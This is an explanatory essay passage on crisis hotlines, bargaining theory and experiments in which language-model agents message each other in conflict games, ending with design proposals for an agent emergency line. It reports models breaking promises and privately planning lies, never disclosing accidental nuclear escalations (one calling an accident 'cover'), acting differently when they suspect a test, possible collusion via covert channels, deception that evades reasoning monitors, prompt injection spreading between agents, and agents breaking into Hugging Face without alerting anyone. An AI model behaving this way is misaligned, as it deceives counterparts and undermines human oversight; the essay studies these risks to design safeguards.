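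To be convincing, a strong claimant has to do something a weak one would not dare to do. *The Strategy of Conflict* (Schelling, 1980; first published 1960) describes two people in a rowing boat. If one threatens to tip the boat over unless the other rows, the threat is hard to believe. Rocking the boat works better because the boat might really capsize. Schelling argues that a government likewise cannot raise the risk of war "just by saying so", for example by announcing that it was 2 percent ready for all-out war yesterday and is 7 percent ready today.

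The risk needed to make a signal credible can be large. Suppose that a rival who knows the claimant's strength splits the difference, conceding 50 to a weak claimant and 80 to a strong one. The claimant can mobilize its army to show that it is strong, but mobilizing might itself start a war, from which a weak claimant expects 30 and a strong one 60. If that risk is 60 percent, a weak claimant who bluffs gets 0.4 × 80 + 0.6 × 30 = 50 on average, no more than it would get by being honest. A strong claimant gets 0.4 × 80 + 0.6 × 60 = 68, more than the 60 it expects from simply fighting. At any lower risk, a weak claimant would gain by bluffing, so mobilizing would not show that a claimant is strong. Fearon similarly concludes that costly signals can reveal resolve but don't remove the danger of war and may even increase it.

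This helps explain why Johnson answered Kosygin's threat of 10 June 1967 calmly on the hotline and used the Sixth Fleet to show resolve.

Talk can still carry some information when rivals bargain over several issues or talk at length. *Multi Dimensional Diplomacy* (Trager, 2024) cites work showing that cheap talk about several issues at once can be informative even when talk about one issue alone would reveal nothing. A government that must say which of two demands matters more to it cannot exaggerate both. *Long Cheap Talk* (Aumann and Hart, 2003) shows that a long conversation can achieve more than a single message, even when one side is better informed. Both results suggest that ambassadors, who can trade one issue against another over several meetings, have an advantage over two leaders exchanging short notes about a single demand.

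Fearon's other main explanation for war applies even when both sides know exactly how strong they are and that one of them is growing stronger. The rising government can promise not to demand more later, but nobody can hold it to that promise once it has the power to break it. The declining government may then prefer to fight now. Sending the promise over a hotline would not make it binding.

### Confirming the confirmation

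In all these examples the message arrives and both sides know that it has. Real messages can go missing, and so can the replies that confirm them. This prevents the two sides from reaching common knowledge, in which everyone knows a fact, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on without end. Rubinstein's *The Electronic Mail Game* (1989) showed how much trouble this can cause. Strzalecki retells the problem as a story about two generals facing a common enemy.

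The generals, North and South, face an enemy that is equally likely to be weak or strong. If both attack a weak enemy, each gains 10. A general who attacks alone, or attacks a strong enemy, loses 10, and one who stays put gets 0. Only North finds out whether the enemy is weak. If it is, North's computer sends South an e-mail, South's computer automatically confirms it, North's confirms the confirmation, and so on. Each e-mail has a one-in-ten chance of getting lost, and the exchange stops when one does.

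The generals now reason as follows:

1. South, having received nothing, thinks the enemy is probably strong. The chance is 0.5 / (0.5 + 0.05), or 91 percent, so South stays put.
2. North has sent the first e-mail but received no confirmation. Either the e-mail got lost, which has a probability of 0.1, or it arrived and the confirmation got lost, which has a probability of 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09. So there is a 53 percent chance that South received nothing and is staying put. North would probably be attacking alone, and stays put too.
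3. South has received the first e-mail and confirmed it, but heard nothing more. By the same arithmetic, there is a 53 percent chance that the confirmation got lost. In that case North is in the position described in step 2 and won't attack, so South doesn't either.

The same reasoning applies after any number of e-mails. A general waiting for the next confirmation always thinks his own last e-mail is slightly more likely to have been lost than the reply. So neither attacks even after two hundred e-mails, although both have long known that the enemy is weak.

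Rubinstein presents this as a paradox, and it is hard to believe that real generals would hesitate after a dozen confirmations. People rarely follow such a chain of reasoning for more than a few steps, but a computer program that followed it to the end might not attack. Morris (2002), in *Faulty Communication*, found that the result also holds with more realistic timing and more than two players.

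The generals can do much better by agreeing on a default before they part. Suppose they agree that, if the enemy is weak, North will send one e-mail and then attack. South will attack if the e-mail arrives, and neither will send a confirmation. When South receives the e-mail, it knows that North is attacking. North knows that South will join in nine times out of ten, so attacking is worth 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 10 = 8. Neither has a reason to deviate from the plan. The attack still fails one time in ten, but with endless confirmations it failed every time, because each missing reply gave a general a new reason to doubt. The plan can be common knowledge because the generals agreed on it face to face, where each could see that the other had understood.

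An agreed default also helps when both sides talk at once. Suppose two ships are on crossing courses, and each captain would rather hold course and have the other give way. If both announce that they are holding course, and then both offer to turn, they still haven't settled who will give way. Farrell and Rabin compare this with two people on a sidewalk who keep stepping the same way. They conclude that a rigid convention may work better than talk when nobody knows who should speak first. But they generally prefer talk when one person can speak and the other can listen, because conventions rarely suit the particular case. The 1972 agreement gave captains both standing rules about who must stay clear and signals for announcing a turn.

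### Restraint in repeated encounters

Captains could break those rules without being taken to court, so the rules needed some other support. Repeated encounters can provide it. Farrell and Rabin describe two firms that agree to limit their output, where each firm keeps to its limit as long as the other has never cheated. The same arrangement can work between two navies. Suppose one navy's payoffs from each encounter are as follows.

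| | Other navy shows restraint | Other navy harasses |
|---|---|---|
| Show restraint | 3 | 1 |
| Harass | 4 | 2 |

If the ships meet only once, each navy does better by harassing, whatever the other does. Both therefore harass and get 2 each, instead of the 3 each they would get if both showed restraint. Suppose instead that they expect to keep meeting, and that a detected violation ends restraint for good. A navy that harasses a restrained rival gains 1 in that encounter (4 instead of 3) but, if detected, loses 1 in every later one (2 instead of 3).

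Let w be the weight a navy places on the next encounter compared with the present one. The encounters after that have weights w², w³, and so on, and the weights of all future encounters add up to w/(1 − w). Restraint is worthwhile if this total is at least 1, which requires w to be at least 1/2.

Some violations go unnoticed or look like clumsy seamanship. If the other navy detects only half of them, the expected loss from a violation is halved. Then ½ × w/(1 − w) must be at least 1, so w must be at least 2/3. If it detects one violation in ten, w must be at least 10/11, or about 0.91. The weight w is likely to be low when encounters are rare, when officers expect a war soon, or when a government badly wants to show its resolve immediately.

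Ending restraint for good is a harsh penalty in waters where honest mistakes happen. If each encounter carries a 5 percent chance of an accident that the other side takes for a violation, restraint will more likely than not have collapsed after 14 encounters. A shorter penalty can be nearly as effective. If the navies detect every violation and return to restraint after three encounters of mutual harassment, a weight of about 0.54 is enough to sustain restraint, compared with 0.62 if they return after two. The annual reviews of the 1972 agreement helped the navies identify violations and settle complaints without abandoning the rules.

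Aumann's objection applies here too, since a navy that planned to go on harassing would also want its rival to promise restraint. But a navy has little to lose by testing whether its rival is sincere. If the rival cheats, the navy gets 1 instead of 2 once, then returns to harassment. If the rival is sincere, the navy gets 3 instead of 2 in every encounter. With a weight of 2/3, signing and keeping the agreement is better than continued harassment if the rival is at least 25% likely to be sincere. A government can't run the same test with a nuclear attack, because if it wrongly trusts its rival, it may not get a second encounter. Repetition therefore supports rules about low passes and searchlights much better than it supports promises not to strike first.

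Repetition also fails if one side doesn't value mutual restraint. A coastal state that wants foreign warships to leave may gain no more from polite encounters than from hostile ones. If both are worth 2 to it, it loses nothing when restraint breaks down, so it has no incentive to show restraint, however much weight it gives to the future.

### What the models leave out

These examples treat each government as a single person with settled aims. Fearon does this deliberately, setting aside cases where leaders enjoy the benefits of war while soldiers and citizens bear the costs, although he thinks such cases matter a great deal in practice. Schelling, in the same book as the rowing boat example, calls even an orderly government an imperfect decision system. A quick choice in a crisis may depend on who is in the room or whether somebody has finished a study, and an officer with delegated authority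 may not choose what the president would have chosen. At one point in June 1967, Kosygin and his diplomats in New York were asking for different ceasefires. In such a case, the rival may not know whose message to believe.

The payoffs are also guesses. Nobody could have told Kennedy whether a first strike was worth 3 or 5 to Khrushchev, but whether a promise can help at all depends on that difference. So the models are better at showing which changes make a message more believable than at predicting what a particular government will do. *War Is in the Error Term* goes further and argues that Fearon's conditions are necessary for war but not sufficient, and that explaining why one crisis led to war is like explaining why a tossed coin came up heads.

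The models also leave out ordinary honesty. Farrell and Rabin observe that people lie less, and question each other's statements less, than game theory suggests they should. Naval officers who meet every year may well behave this way. That would make their talk more useful than the models imply, but it would also leave them more exposed to a government willing to lie.

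## How do AI agents behave when they can send messages in a conflict?

Researchers have studied how AI agents use messages in a conflict by having language models play the kinds of games that Schelling and later economists analyzed. Messages usually help the models cooperate when both players stand to gain from it. But the models break many of their promises, and in one detailed simulation of nuclear crises they never told an opponent that an escalation had been an accident. No published experiment seems to have given rival agents a channel like the hotline, and none of those described here tested standing rules for encounters, such as those the two navies agreed to in 1972.

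### Fewer attacks when agents can talk

*Multi-Agent Strategic Games with LLMs* (2026) comes closest to testing whether messages prevent war. In each round, every agent chose to attack or do nothing, and the game ended when any agent attacked. When the agents could post public messages, the share of games with a conflict fell to 42.5 percent. About half of the wars without messages began with agents attacking simultaneously, while more of the wars that still occurred with messages had a single attacker.

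That fits Schelling's account of surprise attack, since reassurance calms only agents that attack out of fear. Reassurance may also leave the victim of a determined attacker less prepared. In their messages, some agents proposed informal rules or reminded the others how well they had cooperated so far, while a few openly argued for striking first.

*Multi-Level Analysis of Communication in Multi-Agent LLM Games* (Tirapongprasert, Das and Dube, 2026) describes an experiment on accidents. Two copies of Gemma 3 12B, a small Google model, played 30 rounds of the prisoner's dilemma, which has the same structure as the two navies' choice between restraint (cooperating) and harassment (defecting). Each choice had a 10 percent chance of being reversed, and the partner couldn't tell a reversed choice from a deliberate one. In half the games, each agent could send one free, non-binding sentence per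 round.

Agents told only to earn as much as possible returned to cooperation after a round of mutual defection 9 percent of the time when they could not send messages and 22 percent of the time when they could. In one game without messages, the two agents fell out of step, each punishing the other for its last move, and eventually both defected in every remaining round. In a game with messages, one agent wrote that it was defecting that round but hoped they could both cooperate afterward, and they soon did.

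A false explanation of an accident can use the same words as an honest one. Some agents in the experiment had secret instructions to deceive, and they broke 84 percent of their promises to cooperate. Against a single partner, this gained them little because the partner stopped cooperating too. Deception worked much better in a four-player game, where each agent could harvest apples or clean up the pollution that would otherwise kill the crop. One deceiver among three well-meaning agents earned 3.76 points a round without messages and 7.13 with them, while each of the others dropped from 2.14 to 1.38. In 43 percent of the rounds in which it harvested, the deceiver had promised to clean. The others could not punish it by refusing to clean, because they would lose their own apples.

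*Cheap Talk Stabilizes Strategic Interaction in LLM Agents* (Lorè, Zhu and Heydari, 2026) is the largest comparison of agents with and without messages. It ran 19,200 ten-round matches with four small models, and in half of the matches agents could send a free one-sentence message before each move. Across four games, messages raised the share of rounds in which both agents cooperated by 26 to 30 percentage points. This result is less informative than the study's size suggests, because the silent agents did not behave like wary rivals. Two of the four models changed their action in more than 90 percent of rounds, even in a game where steady cooperation was always the best strategy. Messages broke this pattern, so much of the gain may have come from steadying erratic players rather than building trust. Messages made the agents less steady in five of the 96 comparisons, and in all five the game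 was described as a social or team situation.

A one-word message can be enough to get agents to cooperate if they all already want the same outcome. In a stag hunt, all players do best if all cooperate, but one who cooperates alone loses out. *Communication Enables Cooperation in LLM Agents* (2025) reports a four-player pilot in which one-word messages raised cooperation among four different models from zero to 96.7 percent. *When Numbers Start Talking* (2026) found that messages had only a limited effect in four games played once, and that structured messages could even hinder coordination when agents had to settle on one of several stable outcomes, particularly if their interests diverged. The two results are compatible because a word is enough to choose between outcomes that everyone likes, but in a game played once it gives nobody a reason to pass up a better payoff.

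Few researchers have varied the channel itself. *Byzantine Cheap Talk* (2026) restricted which agents could see which messages. Cooperation fell when the agents knew about the restriction but stayed almost perfect when they didn't. So the agents seem to have cooperated less because they were unsure what the others had read, much like the generals in Rubinstein's e-mail story, and not because messages were missing.

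Messages can also help agents work together against someone outside the conversation. Tirapongprasert and colleagues warn that agents that behave well individually may collude once they can interact freely. *When Numbers Start Talking* included covert channels in its comparison. An experiment that measures only cooperation between the players would count such collusion as a success.

### Do agents keep their word?

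A version of the diner's dilemma shows why an agent might break a promise. Five diners agree to split the bill equally. An expensive dish is worth $10 to the person eating it and costs $8, while a cheap one is worth $5 and costs $2. If all five order the cheap dish, each comes out $3 ahead. If one switches to the expensive dish, the bill rises to $16 and each pays $3.20. The one who switched is $6.80 ahead, and the others only $1.80. If all five order the expensive dish, each is $2 ahead. Everyone would like the others to order cheaply, so everyone has a reason to promise to do the same.

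In *Cheap Talk, Empty Promise*, Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested nine models on this game and five others. The models broke their public promises in 56.6 percent of cases, with individual rates ranging from 29 percent for a small Qwen model to 68 percent for Gemini 3 Flash. When they could gain by breaking a promise without hurting anyone else, they did so 73 percent of the time, compared with 38 percent when the gain came at the group's expense.

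This is a weak test of honesty, though, because the models had not made the promises themselves. They were told in the prompt that they had announced a certain action, then asked what they would do. The game also lasted only one round, so nobody could punish a liar. In most cases, the model's stated reasoning showed little or no awareness that it was breaking a promise, perhaps because it hadn't made one.

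A second study, *When Agents Lie* (Shi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), let GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.6 and Llama 4 Maverick write their own announcements and play ten rounds in groups of five. How often they did what they announced depended heavily on the game. GPT-5.2 broke 97 percent of its announcements in the diner's dilemma, but only 15 percent in a game where everyone's reward depended on whoever made the least effort. Claude broke none in that game. Its highest rate was 62 percent, in a game where one player had to volunteer to take a loss for the rest. Where broken announcements were most common, the models had usually planned them, writing privately that they would announce one thing and do another.

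Some groups became more honest with experience. Claude agents playing each other broke every promise in the first round of the diner's dilemma and 6 percent in the second, though the rate later rose somewhat. But honesty didn't always bring cooperation. When Claude and GPT-5.2 played in the same group, both at first promised to order the cheap dish and then ordered the expensive one. By the fourth round, both truthfully announced that they would order the expensive dish. Their trust ratings of each other rose from about 1.3 to 4 out of 5, but each still earned $2, the payoff when everybody defects. A naval officer might still value this honesty, because a rival that accurately announces an unfriendly maneuver is easier to avoid.

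*AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026) simulated crises with much higher stakes. GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash each led one of two fictional nuclear powers resembling the United States and the Soviet Union around 1960. On every turn, each model assessed the situation, predicted its opponent's move, announced an intention and then chose one of 30 actions, ranging from complete surrender to a nuclear attack on cities. The action did not have to match the announced intention.

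Across 21 games, actions matched signals 75 percent of the time for GPT-5.2, 72 percent for Claude and 50 percent for Gemini. Claude's actions matched its signals 84 percent of the time at low levels of violence, but only 27 percent of the time in the middle range, where nuclear threats begin to turn into nuclear use. In that range, 70 percent of its actions went further than it had announced. Payne sees this as a cunning strategy of building trust when the stakes are low in order to exploit it when they rise.

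Payne's scale could have produced part of that pattern. It runs from −95 to 1,000 points, and an action counts as a match if it lies within 50 points of the signal. Most conventional options are about 10 points apart, so a model could announce limited sanctions (20 points), carry out artillery and air strikes (60 points), and still score a match. Nuclear options are mostly 75 points or more apart, so going one step beyond the signal usually counts as a mismatch.

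The simulator also changed some moves at random. In one game GPT-5.2 announced an expanded nuclear campaign and chose that action, but a simulated accident turned it into all-out nuclear war. Payne lists this turn as a signal of 725 followed by an action of 1,000, and presents it as the moment the model exploited its reputation for not following through, but the accident caused the gap between the signal and the action.

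### Misread promises and unexplained accidents

Models from different companies can interpret the same announcement differently. In the second study by Shi and colleagues, Llama tended to treat other agents' announcements as commitments and act on them, while GPT-5.2 and Claude treated them as nonbinding talk. A lone Llama agent dining with four Claude agents earned an average of 2 cents a round, compared with $2.62 for each of the others. The gap lasted all ten rounds, even though every agent saw who had broken its word and rated the others' trustworthiness after each round. Llama did slightly worse when it announced last, after hearing everyone else.

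In Payne's crises, the share of predictions that came within 50 points of an opponent's next move ranged from 51 percent for Gemini to 66 percent for Claude. Some of the worst errors came near a deadline. Gemini twice dismissed GPT-5.2's nuclear warnings as bluffs just before GPT-5.2 attacked. Gemini had good reason to expect a bluff, because GPT-5.2 had often announced more than it did. In one of those games, GPT-5.2 had signaled a nuclear threat the turn before and then carried out only a conventional operation. But the approaching deadline had changed what GPT-5.2 was willing to do.

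The accidents are the part of the games most relevant to the hotline. At nuclear levels, each move had a 5 to 15 percent chance of becoming one to three steps more violent than the model had chosen. Only the model that had made the move knew this was unintended. Accidents occurred on 46 turns, in 18 of the 21 games. The program suggested that the model consider telling its opponent, but no model ever did. Claude wrote that its own accident "may actually provide cover for this deliberate nuclear posturing".

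Opponents took the accidents for deliberate aggression. Payne calls this a well-known human bias, blaming other people's character for what circumstances made them do. But the opponents' guess may have been sensible, because accidents affected at most about one nuclear move in seven, while Claude's mid-level moves exceeded its signals 70 percent of the time. An opponent that assumed Claude had exceeded its signals on purpose would probably have been right more often than not.

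The Gemma agents explained themselves much more readily than Payne's models, probably because they had more to gain. In a repeated prisoner's dilemma, both players earn more if they return to cooperating. In Payne's game, any territory one side gained was lost by the other, so a model that admitted an accident might have given up an advantage. Payne's models also differed from Gemma in size and training, so the payoffs may not fully explain the difference.

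Threats rarely seemed to work either. The models issued 285 threats of the form "if you do this, I will do that", and the opponent de-escalated on the next turn after 27 percent of them. Payne concludes that threats failed more often than they succeeded, but does not report how often opponents de-escalated without being threatened, so it is unclear whether the threats had any effect.

A monitor with access to an agent's private reasoning might spot lies that an opponent would miss, but the evidence is mixed. GPT-5.2 and Llama often wrote out their planned lies explicitly. The Gemma agents instructed to deceive did not, and a program that looked for telltale words in their reasoning did no better than chance. A second program, which examined the model's internal activity, perfectly separated the promises the model meant to keep from those it meant to break, but only 25 of the examples were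 promises it meant to keep.

### Small models, dramatic prompts and nothing at stake

| Study | Models | Number of games | Who wrote the messages | Silent games for comparison |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Payne | GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4, Gemini 3 Flash | 21 crises of up to 40 turns | The models | No |
| Shi and colleagues, repeated games | GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.6, Llama 4 Maverick | 2,520 games of ten rounds | The models | No |
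| Shi and colleagues, single round | Nine models | 162 combinations of model, game and group size | The experimenters | No |
| Tirapongprasert and colleagues, two players | Gemma 3 12B | 180 games of 30 rounds | The models | Yes |
| Lorè and colleagues | Four models of 7 to 9 billion parameters | 19,200 matches of ten rounds | The models | Yes |

In all five studies, agents gave up nothing by sending a message and were not bound by what it said. The three studies with the most capable models included no games without messages, so they cannot show what difference the messages made. The other two compared games with and without messages but used small models, which may cooperate or repeat the same moves for reasons that don't apply to larger ones. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have since released stronger models than those in the table.

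Payne's prompts strongly encourage escalation. In one scenario, the side that hesitates "faces total annihilation". Another weighs the nuclear taboo against national annihilation and concludes that "all options must be considered". The scoring also rewards escalation, because the side that took the more violent action generally gained territory, and enough territory won the game. King's College London's *King's study finds AI chose nuclear signalling in 95% of simulated crises* (2026) gives the study's best-known figure as the share of crises with nuclear threats. Payne's paper also gives 95 percent as the share of games in which somebody used a tactical nuclear weapon. Both figures come from a game that rewards escalation, so they don't estimate what the models would do as advisers in a real crisis.

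Still, the prompts don't explain everything. Under the same rules, two copies of GPT-5.2 played a 40-turn game in which neither went beyond announcing that it was considering nuclear weapons. In all 21 games, no model chose any of the eight options for making a concession, however badly it was losing. Deadlines seemed to matter a great deal. GPT-5.2 lost every open-ended game against the other two models but won three-quarters of its games with a deadline, in which it was far more violent. The games with deadlines also had different storylines, so Payne cannot fully separate the two effects.

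The models may also have behaved as they did because they knew they were in an exercise. Claude justified one aggressive move by noting that "the scenario explicitly states this opportunity may not come again", but a president in a real crisis would not call it a scenario. None of the five studies appears to have measured whether its models suspected they were being tested. A model that suspects a test might act tougher because the story seems to call for it, or gentler because it expects to be graded.

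Losing also had no consequences for the models. Charness's students in Barcelona were paid small sums in pesetas, while these agents played for points that disappeared when the program ended. An agent might keep more of its promises if breaking them would lose its company money or customers, particularly if it expected to deal with the same partners again.

Results also depend on how the prompt is worded. *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (2024), by Rivera and colleagues, found that several models tended to escalate in war games. *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (2026) reviews the work since then, including evidence that a model may decide differently if researchers reword a crisis prompt or run it again. In one study it cites, some models recommended a nuclear strike far less often when they reasoned in Japanese instead of English.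 Because results vary this much, Payne's 21 games are too few to show how any one model behaves in any one kind of crisis.

### How these games differ from a hotline

Payne's signals seem to be the closest equivalent to hotline messages, but they may have arrived too late to prevent anything. According to one appendix, a model saw its opponent's signal only on the following turn, when it could also see what the opponent had done. Another passage, however, describes signals as a way to communicate within the turn. If the first description is correct, a model could use a signal to judge its opponent's honesty and decide what to do next, but not to prevent the move that the signal announced.

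In the other experiments, agents usually exchanged messages at a set point in every round. They did not have to decide whether a situation was serious enough to call about, and they could not leave a call unanswered, as Chinese and North Korean officials have done. They also could not point to facts that the other side could check, as Johnson did with the American carriers in 1967. A fair test would run the same crisis many times with and without a hotline that allowed these things, using models at least as capable as Payne's.

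*CoopEval* (2026) is the closest parallel to the 1972 agreement's standing rules. It compares ways of sustaining cooperation among AI agents, including repeated play, reputation, mediators and contracts that commit agents to share their gains. The agents propose contracts and mediators and vote on which to adopt, so they agree on terms before they play, as the two navies did. But the contracts are binding, whereas the naval rules were never binding in any court. According to Shi and colleagues, *CoopEval* also found that repeated play sustained less cooperation when an agent's partners varied. The American and Soviet navies never had that problem, because each always knew it would meet the other again.

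## Which features of the hotline could carry over to AI agents?

Most of the hotline's features have a technical counterpart for AI agents, but agents would not automatically get two of its benefits. Written messages gave leaders time to think, but an agent can answer one almost at once. The leaders who read the messages could also give orders to the armed forces, while an agent may have no power to stop anything but itself. No experiments have tested an emergency line for agents, so the judgments in the last column of the table about how one would work are inferences from the hotline's history, protocol specifications and research on agents.

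| Hotline feature | What it did | Nearest counterpart for agents | Does the function survive? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reserved channel | Made a message stand out | A separate address for emergencies | Yes, if agents rarely use it |
| Proof of the sender | Tied each message to one terminal | Digital signatures | Yes for the company, less so for a single agent |
| Independence from ordinary traffic | Kept working when other links failed | Separate keys and network | Yes, at extra cost |
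| Constant testing | Exposed silent failures | Automatic checks and joint exercises | Yes, with new tests for each new model |
| Exact text and a record | Gave both sides the same words | Fixed forms and signed logs | The record does, but free text is risky |
| Pause for thought | Let leaders consult and check | An enforced delay | Only if designers build it in |
| Access to someone who can order a stop | Reached the head of government | A duty officer with a stop control | Only if people are on the line |

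### What the existing protocol provides

A leading standard for messages between different companies' agents is Agent2Agent, or A2A. Google introduced it in April 2025 and handed it to the Linux Foundation, which hosts open-source projects, that June. One agent first fetches another's agent card, a small file listing that agent's owner, skills, address and login method. It then logs in and sends a message. The second agent either replies or opens a task, which it can pause to ask for more information. Neither agent sees the other's reasoning or tools.

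In *A2ABreak*, Lotfi, Rahman and colleagues (2026) turned version 1.0 of the specification into a map of 37 states and 76 permitted steps, then searched it for ways a participant could do harm without breaking any rule. They confirmed 11 gaps, all of which remain even when every participant turns on every optional safeguard. Several of these would matter in an emergency. The protocol sets no time limit on a paused task, so an agent can wait indefinitely for an answer. Agents that delegate tasks in a circle can all end up waiting for one another. Each agent can identify only whoever contacted it directly, so a request that passes through two companies arrives without the name of whoever started it. The protocol's maintainers are working with the researchers to fix the gaps.

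A2A is designed for handing over work, and emergencies require other features. None of the stages that Lotfi and colleagues describe includes a message that must reach a person. The sender also has to know whose agent card to fetch, but a company under attack may know only the network address the traffic came from.

### A line apart from the rest

The hotline was valuable partly because it carried so few messages. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* (Chan, Wei and colleagues, 2025), a catalogue of shared systems that agents may need, proposes "agent channels" that separate agents' traffic from other traffic. If malicious instructions were spreading from agent to agent, a service could shut its agent channel and leave people's access open. But two agents would most need to ask each other a question at that moment, so an emergency line would have to be separate from the agent channel too.

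Use of the hotline would also have to stay rare. Chan and colleagues warn that spammers could abuse broadcast messages between agents, and that attackers could flood an incident-reporting system to distract from real incidents. Capping how often each company may call would limit both problems.

The original hotline had a radio circuit in case the cable failed. A2A runs over the ordinary web and relies on standard login services, so a company that disconnects its servers and cancels its passwords during an intrusion could cut itself off from the agents it needs to question. An intruder with stolen credentials may also be able to use the line. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, during a test of the agents' hacking ability. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reported unauthorized access to several of its services'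 credentials. An emergency line therefore needs its own keys, stored on machines that neither the security agent nor the systems it defends can reach.

The hotline connected two governments, but an AI agent may encounter any of thousands of companies. If 1,000 companies each wanted a private line to every other, they would need 1,000 × 999 / 2 = 499,500 lines. A shared register of addresses and keys would need only 1,000 entries, but every company would then depend on whoever runs the register.

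### Who is speaking?

The nearest equivalent of the hotline's key tapes is a digital signature. The sender uses a secret key to compute a short code from the message. Anyone with the matching public key can check the code but cannot produce one. A valid signature points to the holder of one key, which makes it better evidence for an outsider than the tape was. Both capitals held a copy of each tape, so neither could have proved to an outsider which of them had written a message.

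A signature is useful only if the receiver already knows whose key it is. A2A makes signing optional, and *We Have All the Cards* (2026) points out that a correctly signed agent card can still contain false claims or instructions meant to sway its reader. Lotfi and colleagues propose that a trusted third party vouch for an agent's skills, and that agents get that party's key from a source fixed in advance, never from an address in the card. The hotline had the same protection because couriers carried its key tapes.

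Signing a message identifies its sender but doesn't verify its contents, so agents can adopt signing on their own and still act together on a false claim. Tomer Simon (2026), in *The Crowd in the Machine*, studied the published record of the July incident. Some of the agents began signing their messages because anyone could post under any name. But agents had passed one another a false expectation about how the test would be graded, and the group kept acting on it.

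AI agents are harder to identify because a company can run hundreds of copies with the same key, or replace the underlying model overnight and keep the name. Chan and colleagues propose an ID for each "instance", a single running copy with its own history and tools, and identity binding, which ties an agent to a person or company that can answer for it. On an emergency line, knowing which company a message comes from probably matters more than knowing which copy sent it. The Pentagon's operators changed with every shift, and Moscow needed to know only that a message came from the American terminal. Someone at the company must still be able to tell which copy to stop.

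Sometimes the party affected by an agent does not know who owns it. *Who Owns This Agent?* (2026) proposes a way to trace an agent without registering every agent in advance. The affected party puts distinctive content where the agent will read it, and the company that supplies the model searches its records for that content. This should work when the agent runs on a supplier's servers. But Chan and colleagues note that no intermediary can monitor an agent that someone runs on their own machine.

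Government work on standards has only begun. In *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization*, Booth, Fisher and colleagues (2026) of the US standards agency, NIST, asked how an agent could prove its authority for a particular action and how to keep tamper-proof logs. Galluzzo (2026) reports in *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity* that the paper drew more than 600 formal responses. NIST's first project will cover agents inside organizations and leave out external agents from untrusted sources, which an emergency line would most need to identify.

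### Tests, and text that can take over its reader

Software can check every minute that a line is open, far more often than the hotline's operators did. But the operators' test messages, which included the rules of golf, also tested whether the translators understood them. Agents need a similar test, because two companies can use the same form but mean different things by its fields. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a framework written for the Australian government, gives "deadline" and "authorised" as examples of such fields and recommends joint exercises in a shared test environment.

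A company should probably repeat such an exercise whenever it changes its agent's model, since a new model may read an old form differently. Some exercises should include calling the duty officers to check that they answer. Simon notes that models often recognize tests and may act differently during them. An agent that behaves well in an exercise may therefore behave differently in an emergency. The hotline did not have this problem, because everyone knew which messages were tests.

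Text is more dangerous for agents than it was for leaders. Khrushchev's letters could mislead or frighten Kennedy but not take control of him. A language model reads instructions and information in the same stream of words, so a hostile message can make it do something its principal never wanted, including passing the same instructions on to other agents. Reid and colleagues cite 506 such attempts in 72 hours on a single social platform for AI agents. Even the agent card is a risk, because it enters the model's input before the conversation begins. The Agentic AI Foundation's guide to A2A advises developers to treat the card as untrusted.

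As one defense, Reid and colleagues suggest rewording messages before an agent reads them, which can break up hidden instructions. But rewording conflicts with the hotline's principle that both sides see the same words. A line for agents could satisfy both aims with a form that has a few fixed choices, like the signal codes that ships use. Ordinary software would check the form and reject anything outside the permitted choices, and the log would keep the exact original for people. Only people could send each other free text. However, an agent could not report anything that the form's designers had not foreseen.

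The record could be better than the hotline's. Reid and colleagues recommend a shared log in which any later change can be detected, with each company signing the entries about its own agents. They note that signing an entry commits the company to its account of what happened but doesn't prove that the account is true.

### Milliseconds and minutes

The hotline created a pause because people needed time to write, translate and discuss messages. Agents can do all of this in almost no time. If an agent takes ten actions a second and a duty officer needs five minutes to reach a screen and understand the problem, the agent will have taken 3,000 actions by then.

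So designers would have to impose the pause. Stock exchanges already do this with circuit breakers, which halt trading automatically when prices move too sharply. Reid and colleagues propose similar breakers for markets full of AI agents, along with compulsory delays between an agent's decision and its effect. They cite the Flash Crash of 2010, when US stocks temporarily lost roughly $1 trillion in value. Algorithmic trading may have contributed to the crash.

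A delay is riskier in computer security, where waiting may help an intruder. The agent should therefore delay steps that are hard to undo, such as deleting files or cutting off a business partner, but slow suspicious traffic at once. *A2H* (2026), a proposed protocol for agents to contact people, similarly has an agent call a person when it has low confidence in its next action, when that action is irreversible, or when the agent is stuck in a loop. The low-confidence trigger would not help two agents that are both confident and both wrong, so the irreversibility trigger matters most here.

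Chan and colleagues warn that developers and users may supervise agents less if they can easily reverse what the agents do. Chinese officials object to a crisis line with the United States for much the same reason, that a safeguard can make people careless.

### Who can order a stop?

Johnson and Kosygin could each give orders to their forces. A security agent can usually pause its own work, but perhaps not the company's other agents, and it may have no right to promise anything for the company. The other side cannot easily find out how much authority the agent has. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) points out that an A2A request carries login credentials but not the legal documents that set out what the agent may do for its principal.

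An agent's authority can also change during a conversation. In an example from Reid and colleagues, a company lets its purchasing agent spend up to $20,000, then corrects the limit to $10,000 while the agent is still negotiating. The agent checked its limit only at the start, so it agrees to a price the company no longer allows.

An emergency message should therefore ask only for something the agent can certainly do, such as "pause this scan for ten minutes", and the sender's software should check the agent's permission at that moment. Larger requests need to go to a person. Chan and colleagues describe an "oversight layer", which monitors for problems and lets a person or another trusted system intervene, but people may ignore its warnings if there are too many.

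The hotline should automatically notify duty officers at both companies whenever an agent uses it. This is safer than letting the agent decide whether people hear about an emergency. Simon reports that only a handful of the agents in the July incident considered alerting a person, and none did.

### Agents, people or both?

A line connecting only agents would be fast because they are already watching the traffic and can compare addresses and times in seconds, much as American and Russian duty officers exchanged positions over Syria. But a hostile message could take over the agent that reads it, and the agents may not be able to make binding commitments for their companies.

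A line that connects only people avoids most of those problems. A security manager can order every agent in the company to stop, can recognize a familiar voice, and will be held accountable for lying. This may be enough when people have hours to respond, as with the planned US–Chinese channel for AI incidents. But in an incident between two companies' security systems, the damage may be complete before either manager reads the first message.

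Using both agents and people seems best for fast disputes. Agents would exchange a few fixed facts and pause briefly, while people would receive the same messages and make any larger decisions. The main risk is that an agent and its manager contradict each other, as Kosygin and his diplomats did in June 1967. Letting a person's message override an agent's, and having the agent stop sending messages once a person has taken over, would reduce the confusion.

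### Could agents use the line to collude?

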